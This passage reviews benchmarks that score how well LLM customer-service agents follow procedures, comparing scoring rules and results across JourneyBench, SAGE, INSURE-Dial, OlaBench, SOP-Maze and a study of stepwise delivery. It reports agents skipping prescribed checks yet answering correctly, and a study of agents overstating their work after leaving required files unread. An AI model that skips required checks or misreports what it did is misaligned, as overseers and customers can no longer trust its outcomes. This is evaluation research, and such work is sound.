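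A language model drafted ten graphs, and five contact-center agents reviewed each one for logic, coherence and suitable difficulty. All five agents approved four graphs on all three criteria. Balaji and colleagues used three of those four, which cover telecommunications, online shopping and loan applications. Although human experts approved these procedures, none comes from a real company's manual.

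A program then lists every path through each graph and prepares tool responses that lead the agent down the right branches. For example, if a branch requires a credit score of at least 720, the tool might return 721. GPT-4o plays the customer from a brief covering the path and the information to give. JourneyBench scores the path because it treats the tools as black boxes with prepared answers, so there is no final database to compare.

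Each path produces up to three types of scenario. In the *correct context* scenario, the customer has all the necessary information and every tool works. In the *missing parameter* scenario, the customer lacks something, such as an account number, and the expected sequence leaves out the calls that need it. In the *failing function* scenario, a tool returns an error and the expected sequence leaves out the calls that depend on that tool. The last two test whether an agent stops when it should. After removing duplicates, Balaji and colleagues had 703 conversations, averaging about 11 turns and 3.3 tool calls each.

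### The User Journey Coverage Score

If the agent calls exactly the expected sequence of tools, the conversation's score is the share of arguments that the agent got right:

conversation score = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_L) / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_L)

Here L is the number of expected calls, E_i is the number of arguments that call i should have, and C_i is the number of those the agent supplied correctly. If any call is missing, extra or out of order, the conversation scores 0. The User Journey Coverage Score is the average over all conversations.

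Suppose a loan conversation requires four calls: verify the applicant's identity, fetch the credit report, analyze the credit score and evaluate the risk. The first three take one argument each, and the risk evaluation takes two, the applicant's ID and financial status. The customer gives a credit score of 720, but the agent enters 700, copied from an example in the tool's description. Balaji and colleagues observed this error. The sequence of calls is right and so are four of the five arguments, so the conversation scores 0.8.

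If the agent makes the same calls but fetches the credit report twice, the conversation scores 0, just as it would if the agent skipped the identity check.

An average of such scores is hard to interpret by itself. A result of 0.72 could mean that 72% of the conversations were perfect and the rest had the wrong sequence, or that 80% had the right sequence, with 90% of their arguments correct on average. A company would want to know which, because wrong arguments and skipped checks need different fixes.

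### Two agent designs under pressure

Balaji and colleagues tested two designs. The static-prompt agent has the whole procedure in its prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. The dynamic-prompt agent gets one node of the procedure graph at a time. After each tool call, ordinary software evaluates the graph's conditions, selects the next node and replaces both the prompt and the available tools.

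| Model | Design | Average over domains | Correct context | Failing function | Missing parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Static | 0.564 | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Static | 0.437 | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Dynamic | 0.649 | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Static | 0.253 | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
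| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dynamic | 0.578 | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | Static | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
| Llama 3.3 | Dynamic | 0.330 | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.332 |

GPT-4o scores about 0.87 with either design when nothing goes wrong. The dynamic design helps it only in the other two scenarios. With the static design, its score falls to 0.511 when a tool fails and 0.309 when information is missing. A test with only cooperative customers and working tools would not have shown this difference.

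In one published conversation, the tool for verifying the customer returns an error, and the customer asks whether there is an outage in the area. The static agent checks and reports one, although the procedure does not allow an outage check before verification. The dynamic agent has no outage tool at that node, so it can't make the same mistake.

The dynamic agent is less stable across the scenarios than Balaji and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o's score drops from 0.873 to 0.530 when the customer lacks a piece of information. GPT-4o-mini scores higher when a tool fails than when every tool works, probably because the failure shortens the expected sequence and leaves fewer calls to get wrong.

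GPT-4o-mini improved greatly in JourneyBench when it saw one step at a time, but it lost 26 points in the compiled-procedure study when it saw the program in parts. The most likely reason is that JourneyBench uses software to move the agent through the graph and remove the tools it shouldn't use, while the other study made the model report each step itself and left all its tools available. If so, the dynamic agent's score partly measures the software around the model, which makes the benchmark less informative about the model itself. The score may still suit a company that is buying the complete system, and Observe.AI reports that it uses this design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

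### Harmless extra calls

Critics often complain that scoring sequences punishes an agent for harmless extra work. Fetching the same credit report twice wastes a moment, and treating it like skipping an identity check seems wrong.

Defenders of strict matching can reply that extra calls can do harm, because they take time and some open a customer's private records for no reason. JourneyBench also constructs each scenario to have one correct sequence, which makes exact matching more reasonable than it would be in an open-ended task. But in real conversations, an agent can have good reasons to repeat a call. Balaji and colleagues present one such exchange as an advantage of their agent over an old-fashioned phone menu. A customer first says "salaried", then corrects this to "self-employed", and the agent collects the income details again. Under their score, such a conversation would get 0 unless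 the expected sequence included the repeated call.

The graph in UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench is less strict, because it specifies only what must come before an action. It also allows alternative steps. For example, an agent in the online market can check whether a customer has already used a coupon in either the list of used coupons or the order history.

The sequence check can change a score considerably. In the compiled-procedure study, GPT-4o-mini failed 64 of the 125 Bank tasks when it saw the program in parts. In 19 of those failures, the final database was right and the agent had broken no constraint, so the run failed only on the sequence. Yu, Yin and colleagues link this to the model's habit of making more checks after it had completed the request. Their count does not separate runs that only added unnecessary checks from runs that skipped a necessary one. Passing all 19 would raise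 the model's score from 48.8% to 64.0%, still below the 75.2% it achieved with the full compiled text. The two strongest models had no such failures.

The objection is therefore a good argument against exact matching but a much weaker one against scoring order in general. A designer can require the important verifications, forbid harmful calls and ignore the rest. This takes more work than comparing two lists because someone has to decide which calls belong in each group.

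### What the scores leave out

Neither benchmark scores what the agent says. In the standard setup of UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench, the customer sends one message at the start, which already includes details such as the username and password, and the agent then works alone, so there is little conversation to score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on constraints a program can implement and track, and that others may be harder to program.

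JourneyBench has full conversations, and its score depends on them slightly, since an agent that never asks for the applicant's ID can't enter it correctly. But requirements that don't show up in the tool calls have no effect on the score. The static agent's prompt, for example, has instructions to report the result of every tool call to the customer and to continue only if the customer asks. An agent could ignore both instructions and still score 1. In the outage conversation, the dynamic agent tells the customer that it lacks the tools to check for an outage, when the real obstacle is that the verification has failed. Telling the customer about the failed verification would have been more helpful, but it wouldn't have changed the score.

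Balaji and colleagues did use an LLM judge to check whether their synthetic dialogues resembled real support calls. The judge answered yes-or-no questions that their company uses for quality reviews, such as whether the agent was friendly and concise, and whether it identified what the caller wanted. The conversations scored 84.4% overall, which the researchers consider comparable to production calls. The judge's results don't count toward the User Journey Coverage Score, and the sample questions they give concern general quality, so an agent could do well on them without ever reading out a notice that the procedure requires.

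## The case for scoring what the agent says

In Thailand, a debt collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor, and may not mention the debt (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, 2026). Once the debtor is on the line, the collector must give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. An agent might look up the balance with a tool, but its tool calls would be the same whether it then told the balance to the debtor or to the debtor's neighbor.

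Customer service and healthcare calls have many steps like these. An agent that phones a health insurer may have to identify the patient before it discusses coverage. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI system. Those who favor scoring messages argue that a test that grades only results and tool calls misses these steps, even when they are the main reason for the procedure.

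### Three kinds of obligation

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sorts contact-center guidelines into three kinds. Universal rules apply to the whole conversation. For example, the agent must always show empathy. Workflow rules are the steps for one kind of request, such as booking a flight. Condition rules apply only when something specific happens. For example, the agent must immediately transfer a customer who asks for a human.

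Each kind of rule needs different evidence. An agent can break a universal rule in any message, so a grader has to read all of them. Judging a workflow step requires knowing what the customer wanted and how far the agent had got. A grader can't apply a condition rule without noticing that the condition occurred. A transfer to a human usually appears as a tool call, but the log of tool calls doesn't show that the customer asked for it four messages earlier. The test also has to include the trigger, because a simulated user who never asks for a human gives the agent no chance to break the rule.

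Yang and colleagues label each agent turn with the one guideline that governs it and whether the turn breaks that guideline. This is a simplification, since a reply can complete a workflow step correctly and still be rude.

### How SAGE scores a turn

In a conversation, the next step usually depends on what the customer has just said. *DialFork* (2026) expresses this as a function that takes the current state and the user's input and returns the next state. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a customer-service benchmark on a similar idea.

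They write each SOP as a graph, as JourneyBench does. The right branch depends partly on company records, such as whether the customer has a contract, and partly on the conversation, such as whether the customer is calm. The agent reads the SOP as text and talks to a simulated user, who has a goal, a personality and one of three levels of hostility. At each turn, the agent returns four things:

- the path, meaning the stages of the SOP it has gone through
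- the action it chooses
- its classification of the conversation, for example that the customer wants to cancel
- its message to the customer

The action is only a label in this structured reply, so the agent doesn't operate any real software.

Three LLM judges then classify the same turn, and the majority label for each field counts as correct. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, follows the graph with those labels and the company records to find the correct path and action. The judges also rate the message, and the benchmark averages their ratings. Shi and colleagues use three judges because the single judges they tried tended to favor their own replies and differed in strictness. The rule engine always gives the same answer for the same labels, but those labels can be wrong. If two judges label an irritated customer as calm, the engine may mark the correct action as wrong.

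The scores combine as follows:

logic score = 0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action

overall score = 0.8 × logic score + 0.2 × chat quality

Classification is the share of fields that the agent labels correctly. Path is the share of the correct stages that appear in the agent's path, so extra stages don't lower the score. Action is scored as either right or wrong.

Suppose an irritated telecom customer under contract asks to change package, and the records show a penalty of 100. In the telecom SOP that Shi and colleagues publish, the correct path has five stages: classify the conversation, then check the request type, the contract, the penalty and the customer's mood. Because there is a penalty and the customer is irritated, the agent should transfer the call to a human. Suppose the agent classifies all four fields correctly but stops after the contract check and changes the package.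 Its logic score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3/5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64, or 64 out of 100. If the judges give its friendly message 75, the overall score is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 75 = 66.2.

The customer may now owe a penalty that the agent never checked. Yet the score of 66.2 is close to GPT-4.1's average of 66.8 over the whole benchmark. The action has the smallest weight in the logic score, although it probably matters more to the customer than the agent's classification or path.

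### Correct labels, wrong actions

Shi and colleagues tested 27 models in six scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall average (72.6), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.6), Gemini 3 Pro Preview (71.4) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (71.3). Llama 3.1 8B came last (37.6), partly because the software could not parse 44% of its outputs. Stronger models have since replaced the leaders, so the pattern of errors is more interesting than the ranking.

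The table shows the three parts of the logic score, averaged over all 27 models:

| Scenario | Classification | Path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce refund | 88.0 | 66.0 | 29.5 |
| Online education | 80.2 | 67.0 | 43.0 |
| Airline refund | 72.5 | 64.4 | 29.4 |
| Logistics delivery | 66.9 | 64.3 | 32.3 |
| Telecom package | 65.9 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| Property service | 64.0 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| Average | 72.9 | 67.3 | 41.7 |

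Shi and colleagues conclude that models often classify a request correctly and then take the wrong action. They call this the "Execution Gap". It is widest for e-commerce refunds, which have the most complex procedure.

Part of the gap may arise because the classification score counts each field separately, while one wrong field can be enough to produce the wrong action. If an agent labels each of four fields correctly 72.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 28% of the time. That is lower than the average action score, so the averages alone don't show that models choose wrong actions from correct labels. The e-commerce result is harder to explain this way. With four fields at 88.0% each, an agent would get all of them right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the models chose the right action. Measuring how often models choose the wrong action when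 every field is correct would provide better evidence.

The second finding is that agents stay polite with hostile customers, but their logic gets worse. The average logic score drops from 69.2 with the most cooperative customers to 59.8 with the most hostile, while chat quality drops only from 63.1 to 61.2. In logistics, the logic score falls from 84.0 to 54.5 while chat quality rises from 55.2 to 63.6. In property service, however, logic is better and chat quality is worse with hostile customers.

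Long conversations have a similar effect in some scenarios. In property service, the logic score falls from 63.9 on the first turn to 55.5 on the fifteenth, while chat quality falls only from 64.6 to 62.8. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing history the model has to track. The conversations that last fifteen turns may also be the harder ones.

### Compliance or manners?

Chat quality doesn't fall along with the logic score, as a measure of compliance would be expected to, probably because compliance with instructions makes up only 15% of it. The other criteria are language (20%), a human and emotionally suitable manner (25%), useful content (25%) and user satisfaction (15%). Each judge awards 3, 6 or 9 points for each criterion. A message that seriously violates its instructions but does no worse on the other criteria therefore loses about 10 points of chat quality, and about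 2 points of the overall score, compared with one that follows them perfectly.

Shi and colleagues don't list the SOP among the judges' inputs, so it is unclear how a judge would notice that a message left out something the SOP requires. The telecom SOP also has few requirements for what messages must include. It specifies when the agent should change the package, say goodbye or transfer the call, but not what the agent should tell the customer about the penalty.

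Across models, each of the five ratings closely follows the total chat score (R² above 0.9), and Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is consistent. Some correlation is inevitable because the ratings make up the total. The judges may also base all five ratings on one general impression. They do pick up some differences, though, since Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored higher on language and lower on instructions than its total would suggest.

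Chat quality therefore mostly measures manners. The logic score comes closer to measuring compliance, but it depends on the agent's structured labels rather than what it tells the customer. An agent could choose "transfer to human", tell the customer that no human is available, and still get a perfect logic score. SAGE also scores only turns 1, 5, 10 and 15 and the final turn, so an agent could make a forbidden promise on turn 7 without losing points for it. A checklist of required statements, like the one CXBench gives its judge, would test conversational compliance better.

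### Auditing a call phase by phase

*INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the kind of checklist that human auditors use. In its calls, an AI agent phones a US health insurer to check a patient's coverage for one or two drugs. The dataset has 50 real calls, averaging 71 turns, and 1,000 synthetic ones.

The checklist divides a call into phases: the phone menu, the greeting, identifying the patient, confirming that the plan is active, up to three questions about each drug, and recording the representative's name. Later phases depend on earlier answers. If the insurer can't find the patient's record, for example, the questions about coverage and drugs no longer apply, and the agent loses no points for skipping them.

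Most phases get two verdicts. Information compliance means the required information came up in the call. Procedural compliance also requires the right party to have asked for it first. If the representative mentions that the plan is active before the agent asks, the phase passes on information but fails on procedure. An agent that gives the patient's member ID before anyone asks for it gets the same verdicts. Failing the agent makes sense in the second case, because it gave out personal data too early, but in the first case it fails because the representative volunteered useful information. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that other organizations may treat volunteered information differently.

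The benchmark tests how well models audit finished calls, not how well they make them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the correct start and end of each phase, it got 93.5% of the information verdicts and 92.9% of the procedural verdicts right on the real calls. When it had to find the phases itself, it placed 72.7% of them correctly, but it got every phase right in only 2 of the 50 calls. This is about what we would expect with roughly ten phases per call, since 0.73¹⁰ is about 0.04. No other model in the main comparison got every phase right in any call. Larger models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on single phases but did not close the gap between single-phase and whole-call accuracy.

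For most phases, a prediction had to match the first and last turn exactly. This is stricter than many audits need, because a reviewer who opens the transcript one turn early will still find the passage. The real calls also provide little evidence about the drug questions, because only 14 of them got as far as confirming active coverage.

### Choosing from approved sentences

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues avoid grading free text by having their agent choose from a catalogue of sentences that the client has approved. The agent makes debt-collection calls in Thai. To speak, it calls a reply tool with the numbers of one or more sentences, and the software fills in details such as the balance and speaks the sentences. Because everything the agent says is a tool call, a program can check it.

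A single machine-readable document defines each client's procedure, and the researchers use it to instruct the agent, generate its training data and grade its performance. A typical procedure has 15 states, 7 tools and 57 approved sentences. The test accepts any of the sentences allowed in the current state, so the agent can choose between phrasings or answer a side question before it continues. The 43 scenarios use scripted customers and cover three debt-collection procedures and one other.

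A model with 9 billion parameters passed 15 of the 43 scenarios. After training on 2,506 generated conversations from other procedures, it passed 40. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, passed 37 without this training.

Before training, the small model failed far more often in tool use and final outcomes than in speech in this test. It covered 146 of the 157 required statements, and 150 of the 154 statements it made were allowed somewhere on its path. But it met only 87 of 116 tool requirements and recorded the right outcome in only 22 of 43 calls. The catalogue of approved sentences partly explains this, because an agent can't threaten a debtor if no approved sentence contains a threat.

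The test also doesn't grade 27 of the 35 additional constraints in the representative procedure. The agent reads these 27, but they are in prose, and only the other 8 are in a form that a program can check.

Using one document for everything also means that an error in it can affect both the training data and the answer key. An audit found 11 defects, 3 of which could not be detected from the scores. One of these 3 counted a customer's silence as a successful call in three procedures. Another defect, which was detectable from the scores, led to the balance being disclosed to an unverified caller in about 1% of the generated conversations. Thai law forbids this kind of disclosure. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues therefore warn that following their specification is not the same as complying with the law.

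### Separate scores for quality and policy

Gao, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) separate dialogue quality from policy compliance more clearly in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. Their benchmark, OlaBench, uses real customer-service conversations from industry. An LLM judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on dialogue quality and, separately, on policy compliance. Dialogue quality covers empathy, natural wording and understanding of what the customer wants. Policy compliance covers the required workflow, mandatory and forbidden phrases, privacy, and commitments that the agent has no authority to make.

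A separate set of 1,000 conversations tests for four kinds of risky statement: admitting the platform is liable, claiming a false identity or authority, promising more than the platform can guarantee, and insulting people or merchants.

| Model | Dialogue quality | Policy compliance | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.65 | 3.49 | 50.5% |
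| GPT-5.2 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.55 | 3.44 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.37 | 3.77 | 32.7% |
| OlaMind | 4.03 | 4.19 | 8.7% |

Among the general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1 has the best dialogue quality and almost the highest rate of risky replies. Gemini 3 Pro has lower dialogue quality, but it follows policy best and gives the fewest risky replies. A company that chose a model for its dialogue quality could easily pick one of the riskier ones. OlaMind, which Gao and colleagues trained for this work, does best on all three measures, so good dialogue and compliance are compatible.

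The risk rates are high because experts took these conversations from past sessions with potential safety problems. In daily checks after OlaMind's launch, fewer than 0.05% of its dialogues contained a critical risk.

Even here, scores sometimes mix manners with compliance. The policy rating includes tone, and in one of the scoring guides that Gao and colleagues used to train OlaMind, a friendly form of address such as "Dear" has a higher weight (3) than the penalty for making a guarantee (2).

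### Understanding the customer

An agent also has to understand what the customer means before it can choose the right step. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this without any tools. Its 23 business scenarios come from records of how departments at the Chinese company Meituan use language models. Each of the 397 tasks gives the model a long SOP and an input, usually a conversation, and asks for a decision, a classification or a reply. The July 2026 version (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also counts 3,422 subtasks within those tasks.

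Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, one of the three best models in the 2025 version, got 131 tasks completely right. In another 227, it used the right format but gave a wrong answer. Of these wrong answers, 149 involved misunderstanding the conversation and 151 involved taking a wrong route through the SOP. Some involved both.

In one case, a customer threatens to file a complaint but later says "I'll let it slide this time", and the models still treat the complaint as active. In another, a customer is driving, and the models miss the customer's "yes" because it is mixed with the car's navigation prompts in the transcript. They also take sarcastic praise for a sales offer as genuine interest.

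Wang and colleagues then made the tasks easier in stages, until only a direct question about the difficult point remained. On a task that involved calculating response times, the three best models all reached 90%. On the task with the sarcastic customers, they improved only slightly and leveled off at around 70%. Long instructions therefore explain much of the trouble with calculation but little of that with sarcasm, at least for these models, which are now more than a year old.

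### Are speech rules too vague and too costly to score?

Critics of scoring speech can cite researchers who have tried it. Wang and colleagues describe LLM judges as "costly and unstable". Yang and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to have experts label real conversations turn by turn. Kulkarni and colleagues collected more than 20,000 calls but annotated only 50 by hand because they lacked the resources for more. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether an agent showed empathy. A company might well prefer to score tool calls because those scores are more dependable.

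Designers can make many speech rules less vague by tying them to a situation. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics tutors with 12 rules of the form "if this situation occurs, the agent must meet this criterion". A simulated student creates the situations. When the student asks for the answer, for instance, the judge decides whether the tutor refrained from solving the problem. The student picks from nine actions with equal probability, so rare situations, including those that trigger the rules, come up as often as common ones.

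Human graders can agree closely when the rules are this specific. Two annotators independently labeled every real call in INSURE-Dial, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Whether the agent named the creditor or asked for explicit consent is a similarly factual question. The objection that the rules are vague therefore applies much more to manners than to disclosures, questions and consent.

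A stronger objection is the cost of having experts write specific rules for every procedure and update them when it changes. Cheaper grading methods have their own drawbacks. Wang and colleagues avoid an LLM judge by numbering the reference replies in the SOP. The model writes its own reply and gives the number of the matching reference. A program checks only the number, so the model can give the right number but write the wrong reply. The Thai debt-collection agent avoids this problem because its software speaks the numbered sentence itself, but the agent can't answer questions that its catalogue doesn't cover.

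## Does a correct answer show that the procedure was followed?

If agents rarely reach the right answer without following the steps, a correct decision about a patient or a shipment is good evidence that the agent made the prescribed checks, and evaluators can score the answer without reading the trace. The LLM judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026), which audits customer-support runs, applies a stricter rule: "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". In practice, the two positions conflict only if agents often reach right answers the wrong way, and researchers can measure how often they do.

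How strongly a correct answer suggests that the agent followed the procedure depends on how often agents skip steps and how often they are still right when they do. Suppose an agent skips the checks and guesses in 10 of 100 runs, and answers 81 of the other 90 correctly. If there are two possible answers and a guess is right half the time, 5 of its 86 correct answers, or about 6%, come from runs without checks. If there are 20 equally likely answers, the share is only about 0.6%.

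Agents do skip steps. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Agents that overstated their work were also more likely to miss planted defects than agents that opened every file, so the omissions affected the results in those tasks.

### One procedure, delivered two ways

In *One Step at a Time*, Hans Schabert of Amazon Web Services and Christoph Peters of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich studied this question using Amazon's SOP-Bench. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 procedures with four open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B. Each model attempted every task once under each of two conditions.

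In one condition, the model had the whole SOP in its prompt. In the other, the software released one step at a time, and the model had to carry out each step and report the result in a structured record before it received the next. JourneyBench's dynamic-prompt agent works similarly, except that here the steps come in a fixed order.

Both conditions used the same SOPs, rewritten to name the exact tool and parameters for each step, state the decision thresholds and cover the edge cases. The rewrite also added the capitalized keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY, as defined in RFC 2119, a 1997 document on writing internet standards. In early experiments, adding these keywords alone made almost no difference.

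### Grounded success

Schabert and Peters give each run a coverage score:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called / all expected tools

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least one half. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. A correct answer is ungrounded if the run used fewer than half of the expected tools, and the ungrounded rate is the share of all runs that produce such an answer. TSR is therefore the sum of grounded success and the ungrounded rate.

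Suppose a procedure has eight expected tools and an agent makes 100 attempts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called four or more of the tools | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Called three or fewer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The agent's TSR is 80% and its grounded success is 72%. The eight correct but ungrounded answers are 8% of all trials but 10% of correct answers. These two percentages are easy to mix up, and the gap between them widens as accuracy falls.

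### Why a clearer SOP produced more shortcuts

Before the main comparison, Schabert and Peters tested the effect of the rewriting with DeepSeek V3.2. They averaged the results over 12 procedures, leaving out video annotation because it branches too widely for the half-coverage threshold to work.

| Version of the SOP | TSR | Grounded success | Ungrounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
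| Original text | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Original text plus a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Rewritten, whole | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Rewritten, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

Rewriting raised TSR by 21.8 points, of which 17.8 were grounded. Most of the improvement was real, but the rewritten text also let the model infer some answers without calling the tools. The model needs the risk tool when the SOP only includes an instruction to assess the risk, but it can often estimate the outcome from the task data when the SOP also gives the thresholds. The list of tools added less than a point, so the details of the rules probably mattered more than the tool names.

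A company that revised its SOPs to maximize TSR could easily encourage such shortcuts without noticing.

### How often a correct answer was ungrounded

The main comparison pools the trials from the same 12 procedures, about 1,880 for each model and condition:

| Model | Delivery | Adherent runs | TSR | Grounded success | Ungrounded, share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Whole | 75.9% | 65.5% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
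| Ministral 3 8B | Stepwise | 94.7% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Whole | 86.5% | 81.7% | 78.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Stepwise | 97.2% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM 5 | Whole | 92.0% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 2.1% |
| GLM 5 | Stepwise | 98.9% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Whole | 94.5% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Stepwise | 98.7% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 0.2% |

With the whole SOP in the prompt, ungrounded answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. By the same figures, runs that skipped most of the tools were right between about 19% (Ministral) and 42% (Kimi) of the time. Adherent runs were right 80% to 92% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much harm the skipping did, because models may give up on harder cases. Still, a correct answer was usually good evidence of at least partial adherence, since at least 93% of each model's correct answers came from adherent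 runs.

Business verification is a striking exception. In this procedure, the agent checks a company's registration, licenses, tax identity and owners before a business deals with it. The table counts correct answers among the 90 tasks:

| Model | Whole SOP: correct | Of these, ungrounded | Stepwise: correct | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
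| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

This procedure accounts for about 5% of the trials but roughly half of the ungrounded answers given with the whole SOP. The form of the answer is probably a large part of the reason. According to Nandi and colleagues, the agent ends by either approving the business or escalating the case to a human, so an agent that makes few checks still has a good chance of being right. A bank that relied on such an agent might have no evidence that the agent had checked for sanctioned owners, which is much of the reason for having the procedure.

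Schabert and Peters open their paper by stating that the agents gave these answers without running any prescribed tool, but their measure shows only that the agents called fewer than half of the expected tools. Still, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% changes little. The ungrounded rates over all 12 procedures would then range from about 1.8% to 4.2%, so most of these runs skipped more than 70% of the expected tools.

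On business verification, stepwise delivery looks much worse by TSR than by grounded success. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, but its grounded answers only fell from 37 to 35. Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54, while its grounded answers rose from 37 to 54.

Oddly, though, agents did worse when they made more of the prescribed checks. DeepSeek got 81% right with the whole SOP but only 39% when it received the SOP one step at a time. Some reference answers may not follow from the written SOP, in which case an agent would be marked wrong for obeying it. The stepwise version might also mislead the agents. Either problem would make the 81% a poor guide to how well DeepSeek verifies businesses.

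### What stepwise delivery gained and lost

Stepwise delivery nearly eliminated ungrounded answers for all four models. The method itself partly accounts for this, because the software withholds the next instruction until the model reports on the current one. A model could still report on a step without calling the tool, but the models seldom did.

Ministral's grounded success rose by 6.5 points, mostly because grounded answers replaced ungrounded ones. Its TSR rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of TSR, and all three losses are statistically significant. Schabert and Peters consider this acceptable in exchange for a run that an auditor can inspect. That seems reasonable for checks the law requires, but less so for sorting emails.

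The averages combine large gains and losses on individual procedures. These are the largest changes in grounded success, averaged over the four models:

| Procedure | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Traffic spoofing | +39.8 |
| Patient intake | +13.3 |
| Business verification | +7.6 |
| Referral abuse, harder | −14.0 |
| Video classification | −21.6 |

Stepwise delivery helped most where models had been skipping the tools. On traffic spoofing, Ministral's grounded success rose from 6% to 64% and DeepSeek's from 9% to 68%. The losses were mainly on procedures with complicated branches. A model that is given only the current step can't determine which later rule will matter or take into account that a later step corrects an earlier one.

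In pilot runs of the customer service procedure, stepwise delivery lowered the success rate by 14 points. The step records showed that the models checked the conditions for escalating a case before checking whether the problem was already resolved. An automated SOP editor reversed the order in under a minute, and the loss shrank to 4 points. A model may work around a badly ordered section when it has the whole SOP, but it tends to make the same mistake consistently when it gets one step at a time. The step records do make the mistake much easier to find.

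Schabert and Peters based such corrections only on stepwise runs, using tasks from the same set that they later used for the evaluation. The corrected SOPs may therefore suit stepwise delivery better than SOPs debugged from ordinary conversations would.

Stepwise delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial, because the model processed the growing conversation again at every step, but it made the runs somewhat more predictable. The share of adherent runs that used the most common sequence of tools rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. The smaller increases for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance.

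### Half the tools, in any order

Grounded success is a lenient measure. An agent passes if it calls half the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments, even if it ignores everything they return. In the bank dispute, Run B never looked up the transaction but made two of the three tool calls, so it would count as grounded. An agent that filed the dispute before verifying the customer would also count.

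A stricter threshold changes one of the main findings. Stepwise delivery raises adherence for both GLM and Kimi under the lenient threshold, but if a run must include every expected tool, it lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

The strict figures are also hard to interpret because an agent can have good reasons not to call every tool. For example, the SOP may require the agent to stop if a company fails an early check. Amazon's SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task requires, so Schabert and Peters had to construct the expected sets. For linear procedures, they used all the tools the SOP prescribes. For customer service and video classification, they used the tools that appeared in most of the correct runs with the whole SOP.

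This choice favors whole-SOP delivery because it uses agents' usual behavior in that condition as the standard. The largest loss, on video classification, could be partly an artifact of this choice. Without those two procedures, DeepSeek's change in grounded success rises from +0.4 to +5.0 points, and GLM's from −2.9 to +0.7. The loss on the harder referral abuse procedure doesn't depend on such a list, so it is better evidence that stepwise delivery handles branches poorly.

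Schabert and Peters also tried to measure whether each run was complete. Stepwise delivery looked worse when they took the required tools from correct whole-SOP runs, and whole-SOP delivery looked worse by a similar margin when they took them from correct stepwise runs. They conclude that the drop in ungrounded answers is robust for Ministral but depends on the definition for the three larger models.

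The check on the final answer is also lenient. It accepts any answer that contains the reference text, so a wordy answer could pass by accident, and the researchers only spot-checked this method.

### A tool that contradicts the answer key

Schabert and Peters left the warehouse procedure out of the main study because following it correctly often produces the wrong answer. The agent is supposed to call `validateBarcode` to check whether a package's barcode matches the order. The tool reports a match if the purchase order number is even and a mismatch if it is odd, without comparing the barcodes. The answer key contains separately generated values, which disagree with the tool's results in 62 of the 150 tasks (41%).

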